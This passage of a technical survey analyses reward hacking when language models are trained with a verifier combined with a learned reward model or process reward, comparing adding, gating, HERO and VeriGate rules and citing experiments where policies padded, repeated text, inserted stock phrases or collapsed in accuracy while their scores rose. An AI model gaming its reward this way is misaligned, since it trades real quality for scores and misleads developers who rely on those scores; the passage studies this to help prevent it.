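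where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x. If R is the verifier's result, every accepted response is multiplied by the same factor. Li and colleagues describe this as a filter: training raises the total probability of accepted responses and leaves the mix among them unchanged. If one accepted response in ten was wrong before training, one in ten is wrong afterwards.

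Putting R = V + λS into the same formula removes that protection. For two accepted responses a and b, the odds of a against b are now the reference model's odds multiplied by

exp( λ (S_a − S_b) / β )

Suppose the learned term has weight λ = 0.1, the penalty that limits it has weight β = 0.01, and padding a solution raises its learned score by 1. Because λ is ten times β, the odds of a padded solution over a plain one are multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training would turn a reference model that writes one padded solution for every 99 plain ones into a policy that writes about 222 padded solutions for every plain one.

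Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, and the multiplication experiments showed that even a verifier alone can change the mix of responses. The formula is still useful for predicting the direction of change. A verifier gives two accepted responses the same reward, but a learned reward model almost always scores one higher.

The learned score also keeps favouring some correct responses over others for as long as training continues. If a verifier provides the only reward, updates stop once the policy passes every check, because the reward can't go any higher. But another response nearly always scores slightly higher on a continuous learned score S, so training can keep raising S indefinitely, even after quality has stopped improving.

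Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating this effect in an experiment in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as a required format. They added a small bonus for responses to which a frozen copy of the original policy assigned high probability given the request alone. The bonus is a continuous score from a trained network, but that network is not a reward model because it was not trained to judge quality. The bonus was capped at 0.1 and went only to responses that satisfied at least one constraint.

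The policy, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, learned to repeat itself because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and a judge's rating of how well it answered the request fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 10. The gain in reward that drove this was tiny, with the bonus rising from about 0.02 at the average likelihood before training to about 0.05 at the average likelihood afterwards.

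In this setting, training on the verifier's constraints alone had already lowered the rating to 2.16, mostly because the answers became very short, so adding the bonus made the final rating only slightly worse. But the bonus replaced one kind of bad response with another, even though it was capped and conditional on the verifier's result.

### The best of a hundred responses

Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make responses worse. Suppose a policy writes 100 accepted responses to a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest learned score. Let

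S = U + E

where U is the response's true quality and E is the reward model's error. Suppose that U and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The standard deviation of S is then √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest S averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the chosen response's score, or about 1.77.

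The score is twice the response's actual quality, but the response is still much better than a random one, which would have an average quality of 0. Scoring without error would have selected a response with a quality of about 2.51. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the top score would average 5.61, while the quality of the selected response would average only 1.12.

### When nearly all the gain is error

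The outcome depends heavily on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose E is heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x for every x above 1. The table shows how the top-scoring response changes as the number of candidates grows, with U still normally distributed.

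| Responses compared | Normal error: top score | Normal error: its quality | Heavy-tailed error: top score | Heavy-tailed error: its quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 29 | about 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | about 135 | about 0.04 |

A wider search finds better responses when the error is normally distributed, but when the error is heavy-tailed, it finds responses with higher scores and lower quality. A score of 135 nearly always comes from one enormous error, because quality can't plausibly account for much of it, so the response with that score is about as good as one picked at random.

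*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the learned reward's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises. If both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty for drift raises quality without limit.

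They also show that penalizing drift from the reference model may not prevent the problem. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With the heavy-tailed error above, one response in a billion has an error over 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces errors over a million once in 100,000 responses gains about the same score with a divergence of 0.0003. The quality of its other responses is unchanged, so the average score rises sharply while the average quality hardly changes.

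These results concern policies that exist in principle, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models. They found that scores on ordinary model-written text were approximately normally distributed, and they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and training a policy over millions of responses is a more intensive search.

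### Over-optimisation with ordinary errors

Light tails do not rule out the problem either. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what they called over-optimisation of reward models. They found, according to Kwa and colleagues' summary, that true performance begins to fall if a policy trained on a flawed reward moves too far from its starting point. The proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first, then the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The Codeforces episode in DeepSeek-R1's training resembles this pattern.

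Kwa and colleagues suggest that the explanation is dependence between the reward model's error and the response's quality. The features that fool a reward model, such as padding or false confidence, may also make a response worse, whereas the best-of-100 example assumes that error and quality are unrelated.

Dependence can produce a fall even when every error is normal. In an example adapted from theirs, quality is again standard normal. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but when quality lies between −1 and 1, its error has a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. Responses that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre responses with lucky errors. A developer who raised the threshold from 1 to 3 would see much higher scores and get worse responses. (At still higher thresholds the average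 climbs slowly toward 1, though Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0.)

This dependence is hard to measure in advance. A benchmark can show how often a reward model scores the better of two typical responses higher, but over-optimisation depends on the model's errors on the responses it scores highest.

### What the unhackability theorem implies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average of one reward while lowering the average of the other, and unhackable otherwise.

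"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves its main result for a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, considering all policies, including those that choose actions at random. In this setting, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If the functions for two rewards point in different directions, some change in behaviour raises one average and lowers the other.

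Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on the set of policies considered. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, because a higher proxy reward never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. They prove that a useful unhackable pair of reward functions exists for any finite set of policies.

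The main result applies fairly well to language models. With a limited response length, the number of possible texts is finite, and the model chooses tokens at random, although its weights may not be able to represent every policy.

Suppose the designer cares only about correctness and the verifier is perfect. V alone is then unhackable, because it is the true reward. Adding λS makes the combined reward hackable unless it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even if λ is too small for any wrong response to outscore a right one. For example, with λ = 0.5 and S between 0 and 1, every right response outscores every wrong one. But a policy that is right 90% of the time with an average S of 0.4 gets an average reward of 1.10, while a less accurate policy that is right 80% of the time with an average S of 0.8 gets 1.20.

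If the designer also cares about sound reasoning, V alone is already hackable, because it gives the same reward to valid and invalid solutions. The theorem then gives no reason to prefer V to V + λS. It shows that a harmful change exists, but not whether training will find it or how much damage it would do. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and suggest that limited optimisation of a hackable proxy may be safe.

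*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what a developer usually wants to know. It counts training as reward hacking only if the policy ends with a lower true reward than it started with. By that definition, the policy that is right 80% of the time is not reward hacking if it started at 70%, even though a 90% policy was possible.

### The case for a learned term

The strongest reason to add a learned score is that a reward model trained on independent judgements of quality can supply information the verifier lacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the verifier's record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct responses. If the reward model usually scores sound solutions above accepted errors, the multiplier that favoured padding in the earlier example favours sound solutions just as strongly.

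Whether the reward model penalises errors that the verifier accepts depends on where its labels came from. If developers trained it on the verifier's verdicts, those errors were labelled as correct. The reward model may still favour sound work because of what the underlying language model had already learned, but the labels don't train it to do so.

In instruction following, a verifier can give full credit to a poor answer, which leaves a learned reward much to correct. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a question using exactly five numbers, and it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The verifier gave this full credit. Judges rated it 2 out of 10, but they gave the same model's answer 9.33 when the constraint was removed. Across five model configurations, training on the verifier alone raised the share of prompts whose constraints the models satisfied from 27% to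 45%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Yoon and colleagues then changed the likelihood bonus so that the policy could not keep gaining by making its responses more likely. Before training, they had the original policy answer each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihoods of the two answers, given the request alone, set a range. During training, a response inside the range received a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it satisfied any constraint. A response below the range kept its verifier reward but got no bonus, and a response above the range received no reward.

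With this reward, the models satisfied the constraints on 35% of prompts, and their average quality rating was 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The smaller gain in constraint satisfaction is a drawback, although some of the extra successes under the verifier alone were answers like the five numbers. Using a stronger KL penalty instead worked less well. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty large enough to preserve quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, barely above the original 22.2%, while the ranged bonus reached 28.8% at about the same quality.

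A judge also worked as the source of the bonus. Yoon and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for any response that a judge scored above a fixed threshold. Two models trained this way produced answers with quality ratings between 4.64 and 5.43, and three of the four runs beat the ranged bonus on that measure. The comparison favors the judge-based bonus because the training reward and the final evaluation used the same grading prompt.

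Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward also prevents the catastrophic case, because it limits the size of any single error. But the bonus that led Qwen3-1.7B to repeat itself was bounded too, at the same 0.1 as the bonus that preserved the model's quality. The harmful bonus increased slightly with each increase in likelihood, while the harmless one was constant within its range, so raising the likelihood further within that range did not increase the reward. Yoon and colleagues varied the flat bonus from 0.001 to 1.0, and the policy kept its original quality at every setting.

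## How the combination rule decides what can be traded

Most hybrid rewards rise with each increase in the learned score S, unlike Yoon and colleagues' flat bonus. The formula that combines S with the verifier's result V then determines how much correctness a policy can give up for a higher S and still increase its total reward.

### Adding and gating

The two simplest formulas are:

adding: R = V + λS

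gating: R = V(1 + λS)

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a score for the whole response and a score for each token. Gating instead gives the learned bonus only when the verifier accepts the answer.

Let S lie between 0 and 1, and let λ = 0.2. Under either formula, no wrong answer can outscore a right one. But a less accurate policy can still earn more on average, as the earlier example with 90% and 80% accuracy showed for the additive formula. Suppose strategy A is terse and careful, while strategy B is polished but makes more mistakes. Suppose also that each strategy has the same average style score on its right answers as on its wrong ones.

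| Strategy | Right answers | Average style | Average reward, adding | Average reward, gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.624 |
| B | 50% | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Adding the two rewards gives B a higher score than A. Switching from A to B loses 0.10 in correctness and gains 0.14 in style, because the sum counts style on every response, including the half that are wrong. Gating counts B's style only on its correct answers, so A scores higher.

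The worst case under each rule is easy to derive. Write p for a strategy's accuracy and s for its average style. Its average reward under adding is p + λs, so B beats A whenever

p_A − p_B < λ(s_B − s_A)

The two styles can differ by at most 1, so adding can cost up to λ in accuracy, or 20 percentage points here. Under gating the average reward is p(1 + λs), where s is now the average style of the right answers, and B beats A only if

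p_B / p_A > (1 + λs_A) / (1 + λs_B)

The right-hand side is smallest when A has a style score of 0 and B has a style score of 1, where it equals 1/(1 + λ), or 0.83. A policy that starts at 60% accuracy could therefore increase its reward while its accuracy falls almost to 40% under adding, but only to 50% under gating.

The gap between adding and gating is wider on a hard prompt. Adding can favour a strategy that gives up as much as 20 points of accuracy for better style, but a policy that solves the prompt 5% of the time has only 5 points to lose. A strategy that never solves the prompt therefore earns more reward if its style score is more than 0.25 higher. Gating would not favour any strategy that solves the prompt less than 4.2% of the time.

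The two rules also differ in when they encourage style. Under adding, a 0.1 increase in the learned score s raises the expected reward by 0.02, whatever the accuracy p. Under gating, the same increase raises it by 0.02 times p, which is 0.001 on a prompt solved 5% of the time and 0.019 on one solved 95% of the time. Gating therefore delays most of the pressure on the learned score until the policy can solve the prompt, and then works almost like adding.

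Adding the two scores rewards a response for exploiting errors in either one. A response that fails the check but gets an undeserved high score from the reward model earns up to 0.2 under adding. It earns nothing under gating, where the bonus λVS goes only to outputs that pass both. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts still earns at least 1 under either rule. Gating also removes one reason for having a learned score, which is to give some credit to right answers that the verifier rejects for their form.

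### Experiments with gated rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules using a length limit as the second reward. Programs computed both rewards, so the experiment shows how a policy trades one objective for another without interference from errors in a learned score. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on competition mathematics, that earned 1 for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens.

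The length reward was easier to earn than the correctness reward, and the policy learned it first. After training with GRPO, the share of over-long answers on AIME problems fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the over-length share, which clearly rose only at 0.25. When the length reward counted only for right answers, accuracy recovered to 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over the limit. On MATH and AMC, however, GRPO scored about a point lower with this condition than without it.

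Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested gating with a learned process reward for code. They first released the method under the title *Posterior-GRPO*. Their reward is

R = F + V + V·S

F is 1 if the response has the required format, V is 1 if the program passes every test, and S is a reward model's score, between 0 and 1, for the reasoning that precedes the program. To train the reward model, the researchers had a larger model write reasoning for a coding problem, then improve it in some versions and damage it in others, for example by inserting a factual error or a gap in the logic. The reward model learned to prefer the better version. On a benchmark of 219 pairs that they checked by hand, it chose the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

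The gated reward helped even with this fairly weak reward model. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, averaged 50.4% on coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on tests and format alone, and 58.5% when the gated reasoning score was added. Adding that score also made responses 23.4% shorter on LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks, which is evidence that the gain didn't come from padding.

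Fan and colleagues also removed the gate and added S instead. Within 50 training steps, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 while coding performance stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied S by the share of tests passed, did better than the sum but worse than the strict gate. This is good evidence that a policy will exploit a process reward on failed programs, though the sum tested was extreme. With λ = 1, a failed program with perfect reasoning gets the same reward as a working program with the worst reasoning. The experiment does not show how a sum with λ = 0.2 would have performed.

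The bound for gating is loose at λ = 1 as well. It would allow a policy to give up half its accuracy for a perfect reasoning score. The policy became more accurate instead, perhaps because the reasoning that the reward model scored highly also led to more working programs.

### How the learned score takes over

These bounds all apply to the average reward before GRPO converts rewards into advantages, and that conversion can remove λ. The first section showed that λ cancels in a uniform group when the two rewards are added. It also cancels under gating when every answer is right, because gating and adding then give identical rewards. For example, four right answers with style scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, whether λ is 0.2 or 0.002.

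In a mixed group, the verifier's reward limits how much the learned score affects the advantages. Suppose a group has two right answers with style scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and two wrong answers with the same two scores. If the rewards are added with λ = 0.2, the right answers get advantages of +0.87 and +1.11, so a style gap of 0.6 changes the advantage by 0.24. In the all-right group, the same gap changes it by 2.68, about eleven times as much.

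As the policy improves, more of its groups become uniform. With eight independent responses per prompt, the shares are:

| Success rate on the prompt | Uniform groups |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

If a developer sets λ to 0.2 to keep style a minor consideration, that is roughly what happens at the start of training. By the time the policy solves a typical prompt 95% of the time, two thirds of its groups produce full-sized updates that depend on style alone. Gating doesn't prevent this, because at high success rates nearly every uniform group is all correct and the gate is open. Gating helps only at low success rates, where it gives every answer in an all-wrong group zero instead of letting S rank them, as adding does.

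Dynamic sampling, a part of the DAPO training method, discards uniform groups and samples others in their place. It would confine S to mixed groups if the developer applies the uniformity test to V. If the test uses the combined reward instead, small differences in S make almost every group appear informative, and the filter removes almost nothing. Dynamic sampling also requires more groups to fill a batch, about three times as many at a 95% success rate and thirteen times as many at 99%. It also discards groups in which every answer is wrong, where Tao and colleagues saw the greatest need for a learned score.

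A simpler change is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO does. At λ = 0.2, the four right answers then get advantages of ±0.06 and ±0.02, compared with ±0.5 for two right and two wrong answers, so λ limits the learned reward's influence as intended.

But without dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a minor reward may be too weak to teach anything. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. The model trained with standard GRPO used the right format in 76.3% of responses. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, and accuracy was slightly lower. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. A plausible explanation is that standard GRPO teaches format mainly in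 groups whose correctness scores are equal, where the division magnifies small differences in the format reward. This magnification may be what makes a sound minor reward learnable, though it also lets a policy exploit a flawed learned score.

The remedy that Liu, Dong and colleagues propose, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before adding:

A = A_V + λA_S

GDPO is designed to avoid the information loss that occurs when GRPO normalises a total reward. GRPO gives two responses advantages of ±0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2 (using the sample standard deviation). GDPO gives ±0.71 when the better response wins on one pass-or-fail reward and ±1.41 when it wins on two. In the tool-calling task, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. It also made better use of the gated length reward, reaching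 57.7% on AIME with 12.3% of answers over the length limit.

GDPO suits a hybrid reward because λ still scales the advantages in uniform groups. At λ = 0.2, the four right answers get advantages of ±0.27 and ±0.09. However, GDPO then divides all advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch, which partly undoes this benefit. If a share u of groups is uniform and S is unrelated to correctness, that standard deviation is about √(1 − u + λ²). At λ = 0.2, the effective weight on S is then about 0.20 when the policy solves prompts half the time, 0.33 at a 95% success rate and 0.58 at 99%. If every group were uniform, λ would cancel completely, as in GRPO.

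Separate normalisation also magnifies tiny differences in S, including noise, as GRPO does on chat prompts scored only by a reward model. A program's pass-or-fail reward doesn't have this noise, and *GDPO* includes no experiment with a learned reward.

### Ranking right and wrong answers separately

Tao and colleagues keep the learned score active on wrong answers but confine it to a narrow band. Their method, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), which they presented at ICLR 2026, rescales the reward model's scores among the right answers in a group and, separately, among the wrong ones:

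R = −α + 2αN, if V = 0

R = (1 − β) + 2βN, if V = 1

N = (S − min S) / (max S − min S + ε)

The minimum and maximum cover only the responses in the group with the same verifier result, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. With α and β at 0.05, rewards range from −0.05 to 0.05 for wrong answers and from 0.95 to 1.05 for right answers. If the right answers have raw scores of 2, 5 and 8, their rewards are 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05.

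Rescaling limits the effect of the extreme errors discussed in the previous section. If the best of those three right answers had a raw score of 800 instead of 8, it would still earn only 1.05, though the other two would both earn about 0.95. Rescaling also exaggerates trivial differences, since raw scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 earn the same three rewards as 2, 5 and 8.

When α equals β, the formula is V + 2αN minus a constant, which GRPO removes. HERO is then a sum with λ = 2α and a score that compares each response only with others that have the same verifier result. HERO also behaves like a sum in uniform groups. The four right answers with styles from 0.2 to 0.8 again get ±1.34 and ±0.45 under standard GRPO, whatever the value of β.

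Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions, then trained it with eight responses per prompt and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model. They used three sets of 2,000 problems: one with answers a program could check easily, one with answers it could not, and an even mixture of the two. They tested the model on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two without. For those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

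| Training problems | Test problems | HERO | Verifier only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 62.0 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 66.3 | 57.1 | 54.6 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 56.8 | 47.4 | 55.1 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 56.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 58.8 | 56.1 | 55.1 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 64.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |

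HERO leads in every row. Training with the verifier alone does worst on problems the verifier cannot check, and the resulting model scores slightly below the fine-tuned starting model's 48.2% on the easy tests. The label "hard to verify" may not fit all of these problems, though. Tao and colleagues chose them because the checker had rejected a generated solution, and some of the rejected solutions may have been wrong. On a second base model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO's average lead over the verifier was two to three points after training on easily checked problems.

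Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking wrong answers. When wrong answers received different rewards but every right answer received the same one, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easy tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard ones. This is an argument against strict gating, which discards this ranking. Some of the "wrong" answers were presumably right answers in an unusual form, and a reward model can score these above the rest.

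The best band width also depended on the problems, with α = 0.05 working best for easily checked ones and 0.1 or 0.2 doing better on the mixed set. Since α cancels in uniform groups under standard GRPO, any effect must come from mixed groups. Using a much larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters, made little difference. Scores with it were 62.8% against 62.0% on the easy tests and 71.4% against 73.2% on a hard one.

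HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight that is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on a hard one. The result is puzzling because the weight is the same for every response in a group, so it would cancel when standard GRPO divides the group's rewards by their standard deviation. Either their training code skips that division, or the gain is variation between runs.

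Tao and colleagues also tested plain mixing, giving the verifier 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. Accuracy was 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on the easy tests, and 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4% on a hard benchmark. They describe this kind of mixing as destabilising, but the learned score seems simply to have contributed nothing, since the verifier alone reached 58.3% on the easy tests and 61.0% on what appears to be the same hard benchmark. The reason may be that the learned scores were not rescaled. This reward model's mean score can rise above 30 during training. If the mixture used raw scores, then even with 90% of the weight on the verifier, a wrong answer would beat a correct one if its learned score was more than 9 points higher.

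These gains in accuracy don't test for reward hacking, because the benchmarks score final answers and would not reveal a policy that learned to write right answers in a padded style that the reward model scores higher. Tao and colleagues also found that, within a group, the reward model usually separates right answers from wrong ones well, but, as with Qwen2.5-Math, that doesn't show how well it ranks right answers against each other.

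In the HERO paper's experiments, training with the reward model as the only reward led to reward hacking. On hard-to-verify problems, the mean reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and was near zero by step 150. Yet the paper's main results report 79.6% on the same benchmark for the policy trained this way, presumably from a checkpoint before the collapse. A table of best scores can therefore hide severe hacking. The same plot of learned score against accuracy for HERO would be more informative than its final accuracy.

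### Using the learned score only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the learned score further. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO with the verifier's results. If every answer is right, there is no update. A PRM supplies the advantages only if every answer is wrong.

The PRM scores each step, and VeriGate gives step j of response i the sum of the scores from that step to the end, written cᵢⱼ. (Summed step scores have hazards of their own, which the next section covers.) The advantage for every token in the step is

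Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − mean(c)) / std(c)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all responses in the group. Different parts of one response can thus receive different advantages.

The four rules give the learned score control in different groups, as the next table shows for standard GRPO.

| Rule | Mixed group | All answers right | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Verifier and learned score | Learned score alone | Learned score alone |
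| Gating | Verifier, with the learned score ranking right answers | Learned score alone | No update |
| HERO | Verifier, with the learned score ranking within right and within wrong | Learned score alone | Learned score alone |
| VeriGate | Verifier alone | No update | Learned score alone |

Under VeriGate, no style score can compensate for a wrong answer in groups with both right and wrong answers. S also cannot come to dominate training as the policy answers more of its prompts correctly. However, VeriGate never compares two right answers by their reasoning, so it is of little use to a developer who wants solutions to be readable or valid as well as correct.

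VeriGate's exception for all-wrong groups can also cover a large share of prompts. Agrawal and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the model got no right answer on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After one epoch of ordinary GRPO, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. The PRM would therefore initially control the reward for about four in five DAPO-MATH prompts. But Agrawal and colleagues also show that PRM scores agree much less well with correctness on DAPO-MATH than on MATH-500, and that many correct DAPO-MATH solutions receive low scores. VeriGate would thus rely on the PRM more for harder problems, where the PRM is less reliable.

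The accuracy results nevertheless support the gate. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaging the six reported benchmark scores gives:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Verifier only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| PRM only, one score per response | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per response, with the gate | 26.7% |
| PRM only, separate advantages for steps | 21.7% |
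| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Adding the gate to a PRM that scores whole responses recovers almost 17 points, far more than any refinement in how the PRM assigns credit to steps. But Dr. GRPO, which uses only the verifier, achieves more than half of VeriGate's improvement over GRPO, and it beats VeriGate on MATH-500 by 44.4% to 41.6%.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains as about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, averaging the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Part of the larger model's gain comes from AIME, where its score rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem out of 30.

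To study reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues examined the prompts that still produced no correct answers after an epoch of GRPO. When the PRM's score for the whole response was the only reward, that score rose quickly while the verifier's reward stayed flat. The wrong responses with high PRM scores tended to be longer, with more steps and recurring stylistic words. VeriGate produced far fewer of these high-scoring wrong responses.

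The researchers then scored both policies with Math-Shepherd, a PRM not used to train either one. The policy trained only on the PRM averaged 0.51 from its training PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. A large gap between the two graders is good evidence of hacking, and VeriGate's gap was much smaller. But the two policies got about the same share of answers right, 1.7% and 1.6%, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not come with more correct answers on these prompts. Without the untrained model's scores, it is also unclear whether VeriGate improved the reasoning or only damaged it less than PRM-only training did.

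The hard MATH prompts also show why accuracy can't settle whether a policy is hacking. Training on them with the PRM alone gave an average accuracy of 23.4% on the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9% for the verifier alone and 24.7% for VeriGate. Judged by accuracy, the PRM-only policy looks like a clear success, even though its PRM scores were inflated.

Agrawal and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect less hacking. Their Proposition 3.1 supposes that a policy learns some habit that changes every summed score for a prompt x in the same way:

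c′ᵢⱼ = a(x)·cᵢⱼ + b(x), with a(x) > 0

If every score c becomes a·c + b, with a > 0, the mean changes from mean(c) to a·mean(c) + b and the standard deviation from std(c) to a·std(c). Both a and b cancel, so the advantages don't change. A habit that inflates all scores equally therefore brings no extra advantage. VeriGate shares this property with standard GRPO, which has it for rewards given to whole responses.

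The proposition does not cover a habit that appears in only some of the responses. For example, if four wrong one-step responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the lowest-scoring one has an advantage of −1.34. If an empty phrase such as "this confirms the result" adds 0.5 to the PRM's score and all four responses include it, the advantages do not change. If only the lowest-scoring response includes it, that response's score rises to 0.7 and its advantage to +0.51, so training makes the response, including the phrase, more likely.

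Every new hack starts this way, in a few samples out of many. It brings an advantage the whole time it is spreading, because some responses still lack it. Once every response in the group contains the phrase, the proposition applies again, and the PRM's scores do not train the policy to drop it.

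## Process rewards added up over reasoning steps

A stock phrase can raise a PRM's score for one step. If the training reward sums the scores of all steps, the policy can also raise its total by writing more steps, even ones the PRM scores poorly.

### How step scores become a return

When every step has its own reward, the training algorithm credits a step with its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the response:

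Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The step's advantage is its return minus a baseline. A hybrid reward adds the verifier's result to the reward of the last step.

Suppose γ is 1 and a correct answer adds 1. One response is correct and has six steps, each with a PRM score of 0.95. Another is wrong and has 20 filler steps, each with a score of 0.4. The table shows their total rewards under three ways of counting the step scores. Clipping at 0.9 subtracts 0.9 from each score and sets any positive result to 0.

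| Step scores count as | Correct, 6 steps at 0.95 | Wrong, 20 steps at 0.4 | Effect of one more filler step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.7 | 8.0 | +0.4 |
| Minimum | 1.95 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clipped at 0.9, then summed | 1.0 | −10.0 | −0.5 |

The PRM in this example gives every step of the correct response more than twice the score of any filler step. The wrong response still has the higher total, because each extra step with a positive score adds to the sum. Raising the reward for correctness to 5 only increases the amount of padding needed, since the correct response then earns 10.7 and a wrong response with 27 filler steps earns 10.8. Padding also increases the reward for correct responses. If the policy adds the 20 filler steps to the correct response and keeps its final answer, the total rises from 6.7 to 14.7.

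Discounting limits how much reward a response can gain from padding. With γ at 0.9, the correct response gets 5.04 and the wrong one 3.51. But discounting also shrinks the reward for correct answers that take many steps to reach, so a correct answer at step 50 would add only 0.006 to the return of the first step.

A more accurate scorer would not remove the incentive to add steps. Even with an exact check of the process, such as the executable rules in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the designer must decide whether to reward a step that is true but unnecessary. VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, also sums step scores, but its gate allows those sums only in groups with no correct answer.

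Another option is to reward each achievement only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts, while a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate, though it may still change which attempts score best.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The model solved it in 3.9% of samples before training and in 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer alone. When a judge gave partial credit for five fixed milestones in the solution, the figure reached 92.2%.

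This is a best case, since the researchers wrote the milestones for one problem and tested the model on that same problem. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to avoid the correct solution before training it. Its average reward rose to about 0.6 although it never gave the right answer, so even capped partial credit can rise without any gain in correctness.

### A return of 146 for saying almost nothing

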